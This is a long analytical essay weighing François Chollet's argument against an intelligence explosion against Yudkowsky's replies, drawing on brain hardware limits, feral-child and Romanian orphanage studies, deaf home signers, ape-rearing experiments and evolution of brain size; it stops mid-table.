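Human childhood is a poor guide to how much company a mind needs to become intelligent, because a species can come to depend on anything its surroundings reliably supply. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but people have to get it from food. The usual explanation is that our ancestors ate so much fruit that losing the ability to make it did them no harm. Tooby and Cosmides argue more generally that natural selection shapes which features of the environment an animal's development relies on. Human children may similarly need years of company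 partly because they have nearly always had it.

Yudkowsky adds that engineers can build things that evolution can't reach by small steps, such as wheeled vehicles and steel frames. He also cites a program that taught itself Go in three days. None of this shows that original work in biology, for example, takes little experience, and neither he nor Chollet gives a figure for how much it takes.

### "Bounded, therefore harmless"

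Chollet writes that the context of a piece of software puts a hard limit on how useful it can be. Yudkowsky says that to stop worrying for this reason would be to commit the "bounded, therefore harmless" error, one of several that he collected in 2017 on a page about *harmless supernova* fallacies. A supernova releases a finite amount of energy, but still far too much for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone nearby. The danger depends on how high the limit is. Yudkowsky accepts that even the best possible mind couldn't expand faster than light and would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy, but those limits are far above anything that people have done.

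The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the Econlib post, relies on a limit of this kind. He says that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off, so each gain in intelligence should be smaller than the one before. But shrinking gains can add up to very different totals, depending on how quickly they shrink. The sequence 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on stays below 2 because each gain is half the last. If each gain were 99% of the last, the total would approach 100.

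Caplan also observes that intelligent people don't seem to make themselves more intelligent, even when they spend their careers studying intelligence. One of his readers answered that people have no good way to change how their brains work, but a machine with access to its own source code would have one. That difference is relevant, although a machine with such access might still not be able to improve its code.

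The supernova comparison does only limited damage to Chollet's argument, because he claims that we are already up against a limit, not just that one exists. He supports this with evidence from history and from the lives of gifted people, which anyone who rejects the claim has to address. The fact that a limit might be high also doesn't show that it is.

### Three ways to be more intelligent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known account of what the headroom might consist of. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it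 is no faster than they are.

A richer environment can't make a person's neurons fire more often, so it can't remove the limit on how fast the person thinks. It can provide computers, which perform some steps of a problem almost instantly, but the person still has to decide what to compute and understand the answer. The environment could also hold back a speed superintelligence, because the outside world would seem very slow to it. Bostrom suggests that it might cope partly by being tiny or living in a virtual world. That would help it write proofs and programs, but it wouldn't speed up work that requires growing bacteria.

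A richer environment improves collective intelligence more than any other form, and Chollet would say that civilisation already has it. More people, better institutions and faster communication all increase it, but only up to a point, because some tasks don't divide well. The guide gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one.

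Quality is the hardest form to define and the most important for the dispute. Bostrom explains it by comparing people with other animals, and people in general with those who lack a particular mental ability. The human brain has powerful specialised machinery for vision, so we recognise a face without effort, but we do most other things by slow general reasoning. Bostrom suggests that a digital mind could have equally powerful machinery for other subjects. Tools already provide some of this, as a calculator does for arithmetic. Nobody knows how much of mathematics or engineering would become easy in the same way with the right machinery.

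Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so all three could reach the same results indirectly. He assumes that a mind with one advantage could get whatever it needed to build the rest, which Chollet doubts.

### The brain's physical limits

Carlsmith argues that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit because they depend on the brain, which has specific constraints. The table lists these constraints with his figures for brains and computers, and the last column shows what a better environment could do for a person.

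| Constraint | Human brain | Computer | Effect of a richer environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling rate | At most some hundreds of times a second | About 2 billion clock cycles a second | None |
| Signal speed | At most some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second, using light | None |
| Size | About 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | Up to the size of a warehouse | Good nutrition prevents stunted growth |
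| Energy | About 20 watts | Far more than a brain can use | Almost none |
| Memory | What one brain can hold | Expandable | Books and computers store more, but people have to find it and read it |
| Input and output | Through the senses, speech and movement | Direct transfer between machines | Better tools help, up to the speed at which people can read and speak |
| Reliability | Tires after hours, degrades over decades | Can avoid both | Rest, medicine and checking by other people reduce errors |

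A better environment would barely change the first four constraints and only partly relieve the other three. If these constraints affect how well people think, this counts against Chollet's claim that the environment, not the brain, is the bottleneck.

These figures don't show how much the differences in hardware matter to intelligence. On Carlsmith's numbers, a computer's clock runs about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. But ordinary desktop computers have had clocks that fast since the early 2000s, and for many years they couldn't hold a conversation. A brain makes up for its slow parts by using a vast number of them at once. Another of Caplan's readers objected to treating a neuron as a large, slow transistor, since each neuron controls a great many molecule-sized switches and uses very little energy.

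Biological intelligence may also be near its maximum. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes research suggesting that adding neurons, or speeding up the signals between them, would soon run into physical limits. Neurons communicate by noisy chemical exchanges, and sending information more reliably takes more energy. If this research is right, no environment would make human brains much better. Machines also face trade-offs between noise and energy, but they aren't limited to the 20 watts that a human brain runs on.

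*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument that physics permits minds that think at least tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and exchange experiences, even before any improvement in the quality of their thinking. Copying is an especially clear advantage, because no school or library can duplicate a trained scientist overnight. The supplement adds that being strongly superior in one or two respects might be enough, since human groups have often won by exploiting fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. But those groups all had human brains, so their victories are evidence of what better tools and knowledge can do, which is closer to Chollet's point than to Yudkowsky's.

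### Whether "more intelligent" means anything

All of this assumes that one mind can be more intelligent than another in some useful sense. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends the assumption in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He describes a concept like strength as a bundle of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. We use one word because these abilities usually go together. The word is less useful for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, since each might win at something.

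People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test, which is close to the 0.76 he gives for the grip strength of a person's two hands. He sees the same pattern across species and across AI systems, where GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. There are exceptions, such as Garry Kasparov, whose score of 135 on an IQ test is high but lower than one might expect of the world's best chess player.

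The correlations between people's abilities have causes that may not apply to machines. Schooling, health and age affect many abilities at once, so they make people's test scores rise and fall together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises ranking minds on a single line, which places a narrow AI system below people even though it does some tasks better. A machine might be far above us in some abilities and below us in others for a long time. Alexander expects machines to surpass people in many respects, though perhaps not in all, just as people don't surpass chimpanzees in everything.

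Alexander also cites a correlation of about 0.2 between brain size and intelligence among people, which means size accounts for only about 4% of the variation (0.2² = 0.04). That is a weak basis for predicting what a brain ten times as large could do. He puts more weight on AI, where systems with more computing power and training data have improved at many tasks together. This evidence supports both sides, because a larger network is better at learning from data but still needs the data, which is part of the environment.

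His defence is enough to make an intelligence explosion a coherent idea. He compares it to a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it, so anyone strong enough to open it could become stronger still. He says this doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen.

### How far above us

In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, Bostrom argues that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because we got there first. If intelligence rises gradually in evolution, the first species to cross the threshold for civilisation will probably be only just above it. That would put us near the bottom of the range of minds that can build a civilisation, but the argument doesn't establish where the top is.

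Yudkowsky has drawn a scale on which the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to a person. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues instead that the human range is substantial relative to the space below it. According to AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, chess programs took about four decades to get from the level of human beginners to beating Kasparov, which is hard to explain if all human players are at nearly the same point. AI Impacts doesn't address how far the scale extends above people, so the headroom could still be large even if Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong.

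Some of the proponents' premises are more secure than others. Carlsmith's figures for neurons and chips are measurements, as are Alexander's correlations. The argument from recombination rests on well-established facts about inheritance and on the assumption that important mental machinery has many interdependent parts. The comparison between chimpanzees and people is an analogy when used to make predictions about machines, and so is most of what Bostrom says about quality. Together, these premises show that Chollet hasn't proved that there is a ceiling near human intelligence. They don't establish how much better than humans a mind could do at medicine, engineering or the design of AI. Finding that out would require comparing human performance in each field with the best result possible given the available data and the role of chance.

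## What children raised without human company show

Chollet claims in his essay that children who grow up outside human culture develop no human intelligence. He writes, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in his reply for MIRI, that children who live in the wild from their earliest years "become effectively animals" and can't learn human behaviour or language when they return. Chollet admits that the evidence is scarce. If he is right, an ordinary human brain can do very little without other people, but that wouldn't settle what limits a mind that has had a normal upbringing.

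### Victor and Genie

In January 1800, a boy of about twelve came out of the woods near Saint-Sernin-sur-Rance in southern France. People had caught him several times since 1797, but he had always run away. He didn't speak, and he seemed not to notice the cold. Jean Itard, a young physician in Paris, named him Victor and taught him for five years. Itard described the work in two reports, from 1801 and 1806, published together as *Mémoire et Rapport sur Victor de l’Aveyron*.

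Victor learned to match colours, shapes and drawings, and then to spell *lait* (milk) with letters on cards. According to *Wild and isolated children and the critical age issue for language learning*, he spelled it backwards and then upside down at first, because he had first seen it that way. He came to understand simple written words and could show people what he wanted. When Itard's housekeeper cried for her dead husband while laying the table, Victor stopped what he was doing and comforted her. But he never learned to say more than a few words, and he died in Paris in 1828, aged about 40.

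Genie is the pseudonym of a girl born in California in 1957. From the age of 20 months she lived in a dark bedroom, where her father tied her to a child's toilet by day and in a crib at night. He beat her if she made a sound and let almost nobody near her. She was 13 years and 7 months old when the authorities took her into care in November 1970. Her mental age on early tests was about 13 months.

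Linguists worked with her until the end of 1977. Her vocabulary grew faster than they expected, and within months she communicated very well without words. She learned some basic grammar, but far more slowly than a small child does, and she never fully acquired a first language. After she turned 18, she lived in a series of homes where carers abused her, and she lost much of the language she had learned.

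Victor noticed another person's grief and responded to it, and Genie's choice of early words suggested to the researchers that her thinking was quite advanced, so neither child remained "effectively" an animal. Neither acquired a full language, which is a serious loss but a narrower one than Chollet describes.

### Problems with the cases

We don't know what Victor was like before he lived in the woods. Mannoni recounts in *Itard and His Savage* that Philippe Pinel, the leading psychiatrist of the time, found him just like the "idiots" in the asylums (people with severe intellectual disabilities), while Itard maintained that he was normal. More recently, the psychologist Uta Frith has suggested that he may have been autistic, according to CARTA's *Wild Boy of Aveyron*.

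Itard believed that Victor had lived alone from the age of four or five, when most children already speak in sentences. If Itard was right, isolation doesn't easily explain why Victor showed no trace of earlier speech and regained so little. A disability could explain both his silence and why his family abandoned him. He also had a scar on his neck that looked like the mark of an attempt to cut his throat. Serge Aroles, a French surgeon who has studied the archives on feral children, thinks that Victor was an abused child who did not grow up in the wild.

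Genie's isolation is much better documented, but nobody had tested her abilities properly before it began. A paediatrician who saw her at 14 months thought she might have an intellectual disability, though she was too ill for him to be sure. The doctors who treated her in the 1970s ruled out brain damage and autism. She had also been starved and beaten for more than eleven years, so we can't say how much of the harm came from the lack of company. Her progress is disputed too, and *Contradictions and Unanswered Questions in the Genie Case* (1995) found serious discrepancies between the published accounts of her language.

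Other famous cases are weaker evidence. A missionary in Bengal claimed to have taken two girls, Amala and Kamala, from a wolves' den in 1920, and said that they walked on all fours and howled at night. Nearly everything we know about them comes from his diary, which Aroles concluded he had written years after both girls were dead. Aroles checked every report of a feral child he could find from 1304 to 1954 and accepted only one as genuine. This was Marie-Angélique Memmie Le Blanc, who lived wild in French forests from the age of nine to nineteen and later learned to read and write. She had spent her first nine years among people, so her case suggests that a mind that has already developed can survive ten years without company.

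*Wild and isolated children* also describes a woman known as Chelsea, who grew up in a loving family in rural California. Doctors wrongly diagnosed her as intellectually disabled, and no one discovered that she was only partly deaf until she was 32. The text reports that with hearing aids and teaching she built up a large vocabulary, but her sentences had no apparent word order. Her case suggests that late exposure to language can damage grammar even in someone who was loved and cared for.

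The usual explanation is a critical period, a phase of development in which learning is most efficient. *What Sign Language Reveals about the Critical Period* (2014) argues that Victor would not have acquired French Sign Language even if he had been taught it, because he encountered it too late. Researchers still dispute how strict the period is. For example, the American interpreter Susan Schaller taught sign language to a 27-year-old deaf man who had never had a language. A critical period is a feature of how human brains develop, so a machine need not have one.

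### The Romanian orphanages

When Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell in 1989, Romania's orphanages held large numbers of children who had spent their early lives in cots, with few toys and little attention from adults. These children provide far better evidence than Victor or Genie, because researchers could study many of them, measure how long the deprivation had lasted and compare them with other children.

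*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the Bucharest Early Intervention Project assigned children to different kinds of care at random. Researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and excluded any with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or unusually small or large heads. They drew names from a hat to place half the children with foster families they had found and trained, while the others stayed in institutional care. Because chance decided who left, any earlier disabilities should have been about equally common in both groups. Another 72 children, who lived with their own parents, served as a comparison group.

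Charles Nelson and colleagues published the main results on intelligence in *Science* in 2007. At four and a half, the average IQ was about 81 for the children assigned to foster care, 73 for those assigned to stay in institutions and 109 for those who had always lived with their families. Foster care therefore added about 8 points, roughly a fifth of the 36-point gap between the last two groups. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment* calls this incomplete recovery. Earlier removal from the institutions may have helped more, according to *Early stress exposure*.

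Only the 8-point difference is between randomly assigned groups. Chance didn't decide which children grew up with their own parents, so some of the remaining gap may come from pregnancy, birth or inheritance. But the trial probably understates the harm that institutions do, because the researchers didn't prevent children in the second group from leaving, and many did. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by the age of about 12, the children in the trial had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in an institution.

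The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 Romanian children adopted by British families. They had spent between 1 and 43 months in severe deprivation, 12.5 on average, according to *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*. Most had entered institutions in their first weeks, and when they left depended mainly on political events. The comparison group was 52 children born in Britain and adopted before they were six months old.

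The effects were devastating at first, but most of the children recovered quickly up to the age of six. By adulthood, most were within the normal range of cognitive ability, as Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020) report in *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*. Many of those who had spent more than six months in the institutions still had symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or autism, or were indiscriminately friendly to strangers.

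This is hard to reconcile with Chollet's statement that such children can no longer acquire human behaviour or language. The children here had missed much of what families normally provide in the first years of life, and most later reached a normal level. But they still had some contact with human culture. Adults fed them, they lived among other children, and all had left by the age of three and a half. There is still little evidence beyond Genie about childhoods spent almost entirely alone.

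### Deprivation also changes the brain

Mackes and colleagues scanned the brains of 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones, when most were about 25. The Romanian group's brains were 8.6% smaller on average than the British group's. Within the Romanian group, each extra month in an institution was associated with a brain about 3 cubic centimetres, or 0.27%, smaller. If that rate held across the whole range, someone who left after 41 months would have a brain about a tenth smaller than someone who left after three, more than twenty years after both had moved to a family.

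The Romanian adoptees also scored about 11 points lower on an IQ test. In a statistical model, differences in brain volume accounted for about half of that gap. The estimate for the other half was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The relationship between brain size and months of deprivation remained after the researchers allowed for height, birth weight and genetic variants linked to skull size, so these factors don't explain it well. Poor nutrition is harder to dismiss, since about 69% of the Romanian adoptees had been seriously underweight on arrival. The link between weight on arrival and adult brain volume narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and nobody had recorded what the children ate. The researchers also didn't assign children to different periods of deprivation at random, so the study can't prove that deprivation caused the smaller brains.

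The Bucharest trial gives some independent support. *Associations between physical growth and general cognitive functioning in international adoptees* reports that children who stayed in institutional care had less white matter (the tissue that carries signals between parts of the brain) than children who had always lived at home, while those assigned to foster care did not.

These results matter because Chollet's argument is about what a given brain can do in different environments. Deprivation changes a child's brain as well as the environment, so the low scores of deprived children don't show how much the environment contributes when the brain stays the same.

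Chollet could reply that the environment is still responsible, because it changed the children's brains. That is probably true of how they developed. But by the time of the scans, the Romanian adoptees had lived in British homes for more than twenty years, in conditions much like those of the British adoptees. If their smaller brains caused their lower scores, then their brains were limiting them in a good environment, contrary to Chollet's argument. The evidence for that causal link is a correlation, and harm from a damaged brain is a poor guide to the benefit of an improved one, but the findings don't favour the view that brains hardly matter.

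### Deaf children who invent languages

Researchers can separate the effects of lacking language from the effects of lacking care by studying deaf children with hearing parents. If nobody around these children signs, they may have food, affection and company but no language they can perceive. Many invent gestures, known as home sign, to communicate with their families.

The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow has studied home sign since the 1970s. In 1998 she and Carolyn Mylander compared deaf children in the United States and Taiwan whose parents didn't sign. The children put their gestures in consistent orders, for instance indicating a snack before making the gesture for eating. They also combined several statements into one sentence. The children's systems were similar in the two countries, although their parents gestured differently. The parents' gestures didn't have this structure, so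 the children must have added it themselves.

Deaf children in Nicaragua went much further and created a shared language. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people there had little contact with one another. Then new schools in Managua brought hundreds of deaf children together. The teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish and lip-reading, with little success, but the children combined their home signs in the playground and on the school buses. As younger children joined and learned the signs from older ones, the system grew into what is now Nicaraguan Sign Language.

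In 2004 Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek tested how the language had changed. They asked deaf signers who had joined the community at different times to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans telling the same story usually showed the rolling and the descent in a single gesture, and so did most of the oldest signers. Signers who had joined later usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down. This is a large step towards a full language, because separate signs, like words, can be combined in new ways. The younger children had not copied this separation from the older signers or from hearing people.

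The results count against the idea that a child's mind only absorbs what its culture provides, because these children produced more structure than anyone had given them. But they still grew up within a culture. The home signers had families to communicate with, and it took a community and several intakes of pupils in Managua to create Nicaraguan Sign Language, which is how Chollet would expect people to build something new.

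Research on numbers supports him better. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied adult home signers in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language, spoken or signed. They had jobs, used money, and held up fingers to show how many things they meant. Yet for groups of more than three, they often held up the wrong number of fingers, and they couldn't reliably match one set of objects with another of the same size. Neglect probably doesn't explain this, since they lived among family and friends. They seem to have lacked a list of counting words, which most children memorise before they understand what it is for. If so, exact counting depends on a cultural tool that people with ordinary brains don't usually invent, even in a society full of numbers.

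### A necessary input and a limiting one

Even if Chollet were right about feral children, and no child had ever developed human intelligence without human company, this would show only that company is necessary, not that company, or culture in general, limits the intelligence of a person who has had plenty of it.

Two simple rules could describe how a brain and an environment combine to produce ability. Each is given a value, with 1 for an ordinary brain or an ordinary environment. The first rule multiplies the two values, and the second takes the smaller one.

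| Brain | Environment | Ability if the two multiply | Ability if the smaller one sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under both rules, total isolation gives zero and partial deprivation gives the same partial loss, so studies of deprived children can't show which rule is closer to the truth. The rules give different results only in the last row, where someone has a better brain and an ordinary environment. That is the case that matters for an intelligence explosion, because a machine that improved its own design would be trying to move from the third row to the fourth.

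The rules are much too simple to describe real people, and they assume that the brain's value stays at 1 during deprivation, which the Romanian scans suggest is false. But a more realistic version would have the same problem. To find out what a better brain adds, we need to compare different brains in similar surroundings, as psychologists did when they raised apes in human homes, and studying humans deprived of those surroundings can't replace that comparison.

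Evidence from better-than-normal environments would also help. If people gained nothing from a richer environment, the environment wouldn't be what limits them. The rise in test scores across whole populations during the twentieth century suggests that a richer environment can help, but that doesn't mean better brains wouldn't help too.

### The visual cortex

Yudkowsky replies to the feral-child argument by comparing culture with light. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what we see, doesn't develop well without visual input. When researchers in the 1960s closed one of a kitten's eyes for the first few months of its life, the kitten ended up almost blind in that eye, though the eye was healthy.

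Yudkowsky thinks the visual cortex contains a great deal of inherited machinery for vision, some of which needs light in childhood to develop correctly. This need doesn't show that the cortex starts as a blank slate and gets all its abilities from light. Selection did not favor a visual cortex that could develop without light, because nearly every animal with eyes like ours grew up with light. Our need for vitamin C in food similarly reflects what our ancestors could rely on.

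He adds that if one child in ten had grown up in complete darkness throughout human evolution and first seen light as an adult, people would probably have evolved a visual cortex that didn't need early light. The retina might have sent the brain simple made-up shapes to help it organise itself. Something similar does happen in mammals. Before their eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina and help organise the connections between the eye and the brain.

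The same reasoning applies to children's need for company. That need doesn't show how much information children get from other people, or whether genes could have supplied it instead. Yudkowsky claims only that Chollet can't use the damage done by isolation to infer how much company contributes.

Vision also shows that an input can be essential without being the limit. A person needs light to see, but in full daylight more light doesn't make distant objects sharper. An eagle sees them more sharply in the same light because it has better eyes. It is an open question whether culture plays the same role in intelligence as light does in vision.

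Culture clearly differs from light in that it also supplies knowledge people had to discover. A kitten needs ordinary light with some pattern in it, and almost any scene will do. A child who is to become an engineer needs particular things that took people thousands of years to work out, such as place-value notation and calculus. No plausible change in the human genome would let a child grow up knowing calculus. Yudkowsky's parallel works well where culture triggers development, as light does, but not where it supplies this knowledge.

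A sceptic can therefore make a stronger argument without the wild children. The Nicaraguan home signers had ordinary brains and still lacked exact numbers above three. Perhaps everyone is similarly limited by the lack of ideas that nobody has invented yet, and a more intelligent machine would be too. The sceptic would then have to explain why a better brain couldn't invent those ideas sooner. The home signers' case doesn't explain this, because somebody did invent counting, presumably with an ordinary brain.

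## Whether brains or culture separate humans from apes

Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans also inherit language, tools and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky treats the gap between the two species as a sign of how much a better brain can achieve. Chollet can reply that most of the gap comes from the accumulated knowledge. Giving an ape a human upbringing is one way to separate the two explanations, and several researchers have tried it.

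### Apes raised by people

In 1931, the American psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their son Donald, who was ten months old. They dressed, fed and comforted the two in the same way, and tested both for nine months. At first Gua was quicker to obey spoken requests and to eat with a spoon. By the end Donald had overtaken her, responding to 107 phrases to her 95. Gua never said a word. Donald copied her more than she copied him, and imitated the bark she made for food.

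Keith and Catherine Hayes went further in the late 1940s with Viki, a chimpanzee they raised from infancy until she died at six. They taught her to speak by shaping her lips with their fingers. After long practice she could whisper four words, "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up". Speech was an unfair test because chimpanzees have little control over their voices. Viki did much better at silent tasks such as sorting pictures into groups.

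Kanzi, a bonobo born in 1980, learned to communicate by pressing symbols on a keyboard instead of speaking. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues in Georgia were trying to teach the symbols to his adoptive mother. She learned little, but Kanzi, who had been playing nearby during her lessons, began using them without any training. When he was eight, the researchers gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to have heard before. He carried out 72% correctly, while a two-year-old girl called Alia managed 66%. He also learned to knock sharp flakes off a stone and cut a cord with them to reach food. But his own messages were mostly one or two symbols long, most of them were requests, and he never acquired a child's grammar, though he lived to 44.

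Researchers at the Yerkes laboratories kept some chimpanzees in bare, closed cribs for about their first two years. More than a decade later, these animals still did worse on learning tests than chimpanzees born in the wild.

| | Severe early deprivation | Upbringing among people |
|---|---|---|
| **Human brain** | Genie learned many words but never acquired a full language | Nearly all children speak in full sentences by the age of four or five, and most can learn to read |
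| **Ape brain** | The Yerkes chimpanzees were still slow learners years later | Kanzi understood requests about as well as a two-year-old, but never acquired a child's grammar |

Upbringing makes a difference in both rows, and the kind of brain makes a large difference in the right-hand column. Human intelligence requires both a human brain and human company. The cases are few, and the people who judged the abilities of Gua, Viki and Kanzi had often raised them. Still, the main result is hard to dispute, since no ape has ever learned to read a book, even when raised by humans.

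An ape raised in a human home is limited by its brain, so it can't be true in general that brains hardly matter. Chollet's claim about people could still be true, because an ape's brain could limit it in a human home even if our brains no longer limit us. Testing his claim would require raising a being with a better brain than ours, which nobody has done.

### Where toddlers are ahead of apes

A larger brain might make people better at every kind of thinking, or mainly at a few kinds. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these possibilities by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years from starting school.

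The physical tasks tested understanding of space, quantities, and cause and effect. One task, for example, was to use the noise a cup makes when shaken to work out which cup hides a reward. The social tasks tested communication, copying others, and understanding what others see or intend. The table shows the average percentage of correct responses, overall and for three of the tasks.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
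|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution someone has shown | 86 | 10 | 7 |

Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, so if size simply improved memory, learning and reasoning, the children should have done better on every task. They did far better on the social tasks but only matched the chimpanzees on the physical ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use these skills to learn everything else, from counting to science. They add that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities, which is close to Chollet's view.

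The results have other possible explanations. The children did better on three of the four tasks about causes, so humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including the thoughts behind other people's actions, a possibility Herrmann and colleagues raise themselves. The children were also toddlers, whose brains still had years of development ahead, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Adults would easily beat chimpanzees at the physical tasks, but the experiment can't show how much of that later advantage comes from schooling and how much from a mature brain.

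The copying score depends on only three trials, and upbringing may have lowered it for the apes. In 1993, Michael Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Ann Kruger found that apes with an upbringing much like Kanzi's copied actions about as well as two-year-olds, whereas apes raised by their mothers copied far less. They tested only three apes in each group. If the finding holds, an ape's ability to learn from others depends on who raised it.

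Even if Herrmann and colleagues are right, the difference between humans and apes still depends on the brain. Human brains have a readiness to copy, teach and read intentions that ape brains mostly lack. Evolution produced this change in the brain, and humans benefit from it through culture.

### Passing solutions on

Learning from others matters most when people can build on what they learn. In *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested this with a puzzle box with three stages, each harder and better rewarded than the last. They gave it to groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys.

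Science News' *Kids flex cultural muscles* reports that in groups of four or five children, at least two typically solved the whole puzzle and most of the others reached the second stage. The chimpanzees and capuchins rarely got past the first stage, although their groups were larger. Children who had solved a stage explained it to the others and often gave them some of the stickers they had won, but the chimpanzees and capuchins did neither. One female chimpanzee reached the final stage, but CBS News' *Why chimps didn't invent computers* reports that her solution didn't seem to spread.

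Children who received more teaching, copied more and shared more also got further with the box. But the original experiment didn't include children working alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning: case not closed* reports that children can reach the last stage without any help. Solving the box therefore isn't an example of cumulative culture in the strict sense, meaning knowledge that no one could have invented alone. The finding also means that some of the children's advantage over chimpanzees came from their own problem-solving, which supports Yudkowsky's side.

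Chimpanzees can sometimes improve on what they know. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees were taught a laborious way of getting a token out of a box, then watched a high-ranking female use a faster one. Few switched while the old method still worked. Once the experimenters made it much less efficient, most of those who had watched a skilled chimpanzee switched, and many later combined parts of both methods. Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees for over 30 years, thinks that some of their techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey built up in steps. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes these cases as minimal beside human culture, and notes that researchers have inferred the steps rather than seen them happen. Human and chimpanzee culture may therefore differ in degree, but the difference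 is very large.

### A gain that may happen only once

If people surpassed apes mainly by learning from one another, the Moon landing is weak evidence of what a single better brain can do. Yudkowsky develops this objection to his own position in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). There are far more people than chimpanzees, and people communicate much better. We can't credit better brains with any part of human success that we credit to population size or writing. And a species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once. If our ancestors already made that gain, a mind better than ours might gain nothing comparable.

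One answer is that humans needed better brains to accumulate culture in the first place. Yudkowsky thinks that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. This is a guess, but it fits the case of Kanzi, a bonobo who had human teachers for decades and learned about as much grammar as a toddler.

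He also suspects that people have only just begun to accumulate knowledge efficiently, since they can't copy their skills or share their thoughts directly, the way machines could. If perfect sharing is 100%, people might be at 1%.

The step from passing on no discoveries to passing on 1% of them could still matter more than all later improvements. Suppose a tribe in which everyone must discover fire, traps and poisonous plants for themselves begins to pass on one discovery in a hundred. After enough generations it has a growing stock of knowledge where it previously had none. Passing on every discovery would make that stock grow faster, but the tribe would already have made the change from no accumulation to some. Yudkowsky grants that this is possible, but asks why the printing press, which only made sharing easier, came before an enormous rise in human output. The timing suggests that later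 improvements in sharing can matter a great deal too, though the industrial revolution had many other causes. Yudkowsky is "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past", a judgement about likelihood that he does not claim to have proved.

### Why a costly brain kept growing

Yudkowsky's second argument starts from the disadvantages of the human brain, which uses a fifth of the body's energy and delays the growth of the rest of the body. McElreath (2018) explains in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that this delay leaves children small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer than young apes, so the brain must have helped our ancestors a great deal in some other way.

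Natural selection tends to balance the benefits of using energy in different parts of the body. If a little more energy would do more good in the immune system than in the brain, animals that use it there will leave more offspring, and brains will shrink until one more unit of energy would bring the same benefit in both. Economists call this benefit the marginal return.

Suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring, so that it does the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking is worth little, selection will favour a smaller brain and the saved energy will go elsewhere, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough will buy efficient light bulbs and spend less on lighting. If extra thinking is worth a lot, selection will favour a larger brain than before, just as cheaper light can lead people to light many more rooms.

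Our ancestors' brains grew over several million years. Yudkowsky infers that better wiring had increased the benefit of additional brain size, and that neither more neurons nor more thinking had run into sharply diminishing returns. He sees this as evidence against models of AI in which each equal step in ability needs many times more hardware than the last.

A little algebra shows what this inference depends on. Let *s* be the size of the brain and *e* the efficiency of its wiring, so that the amount of thinking is *e* × *s*. Let *k* be how much the animal gains from thinking, and *c* the cost of each unit of brain. If the benefit grows with the square root of thinking, selection favours the size that maximises

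k√(es) − cs,

which is s = k²e / 4c². If instead the benefit grows with the logarithm of thinking, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the best size is s = k / c, and *e* drops out.

| Change | Best brain size with square-root returns | Best brain size with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
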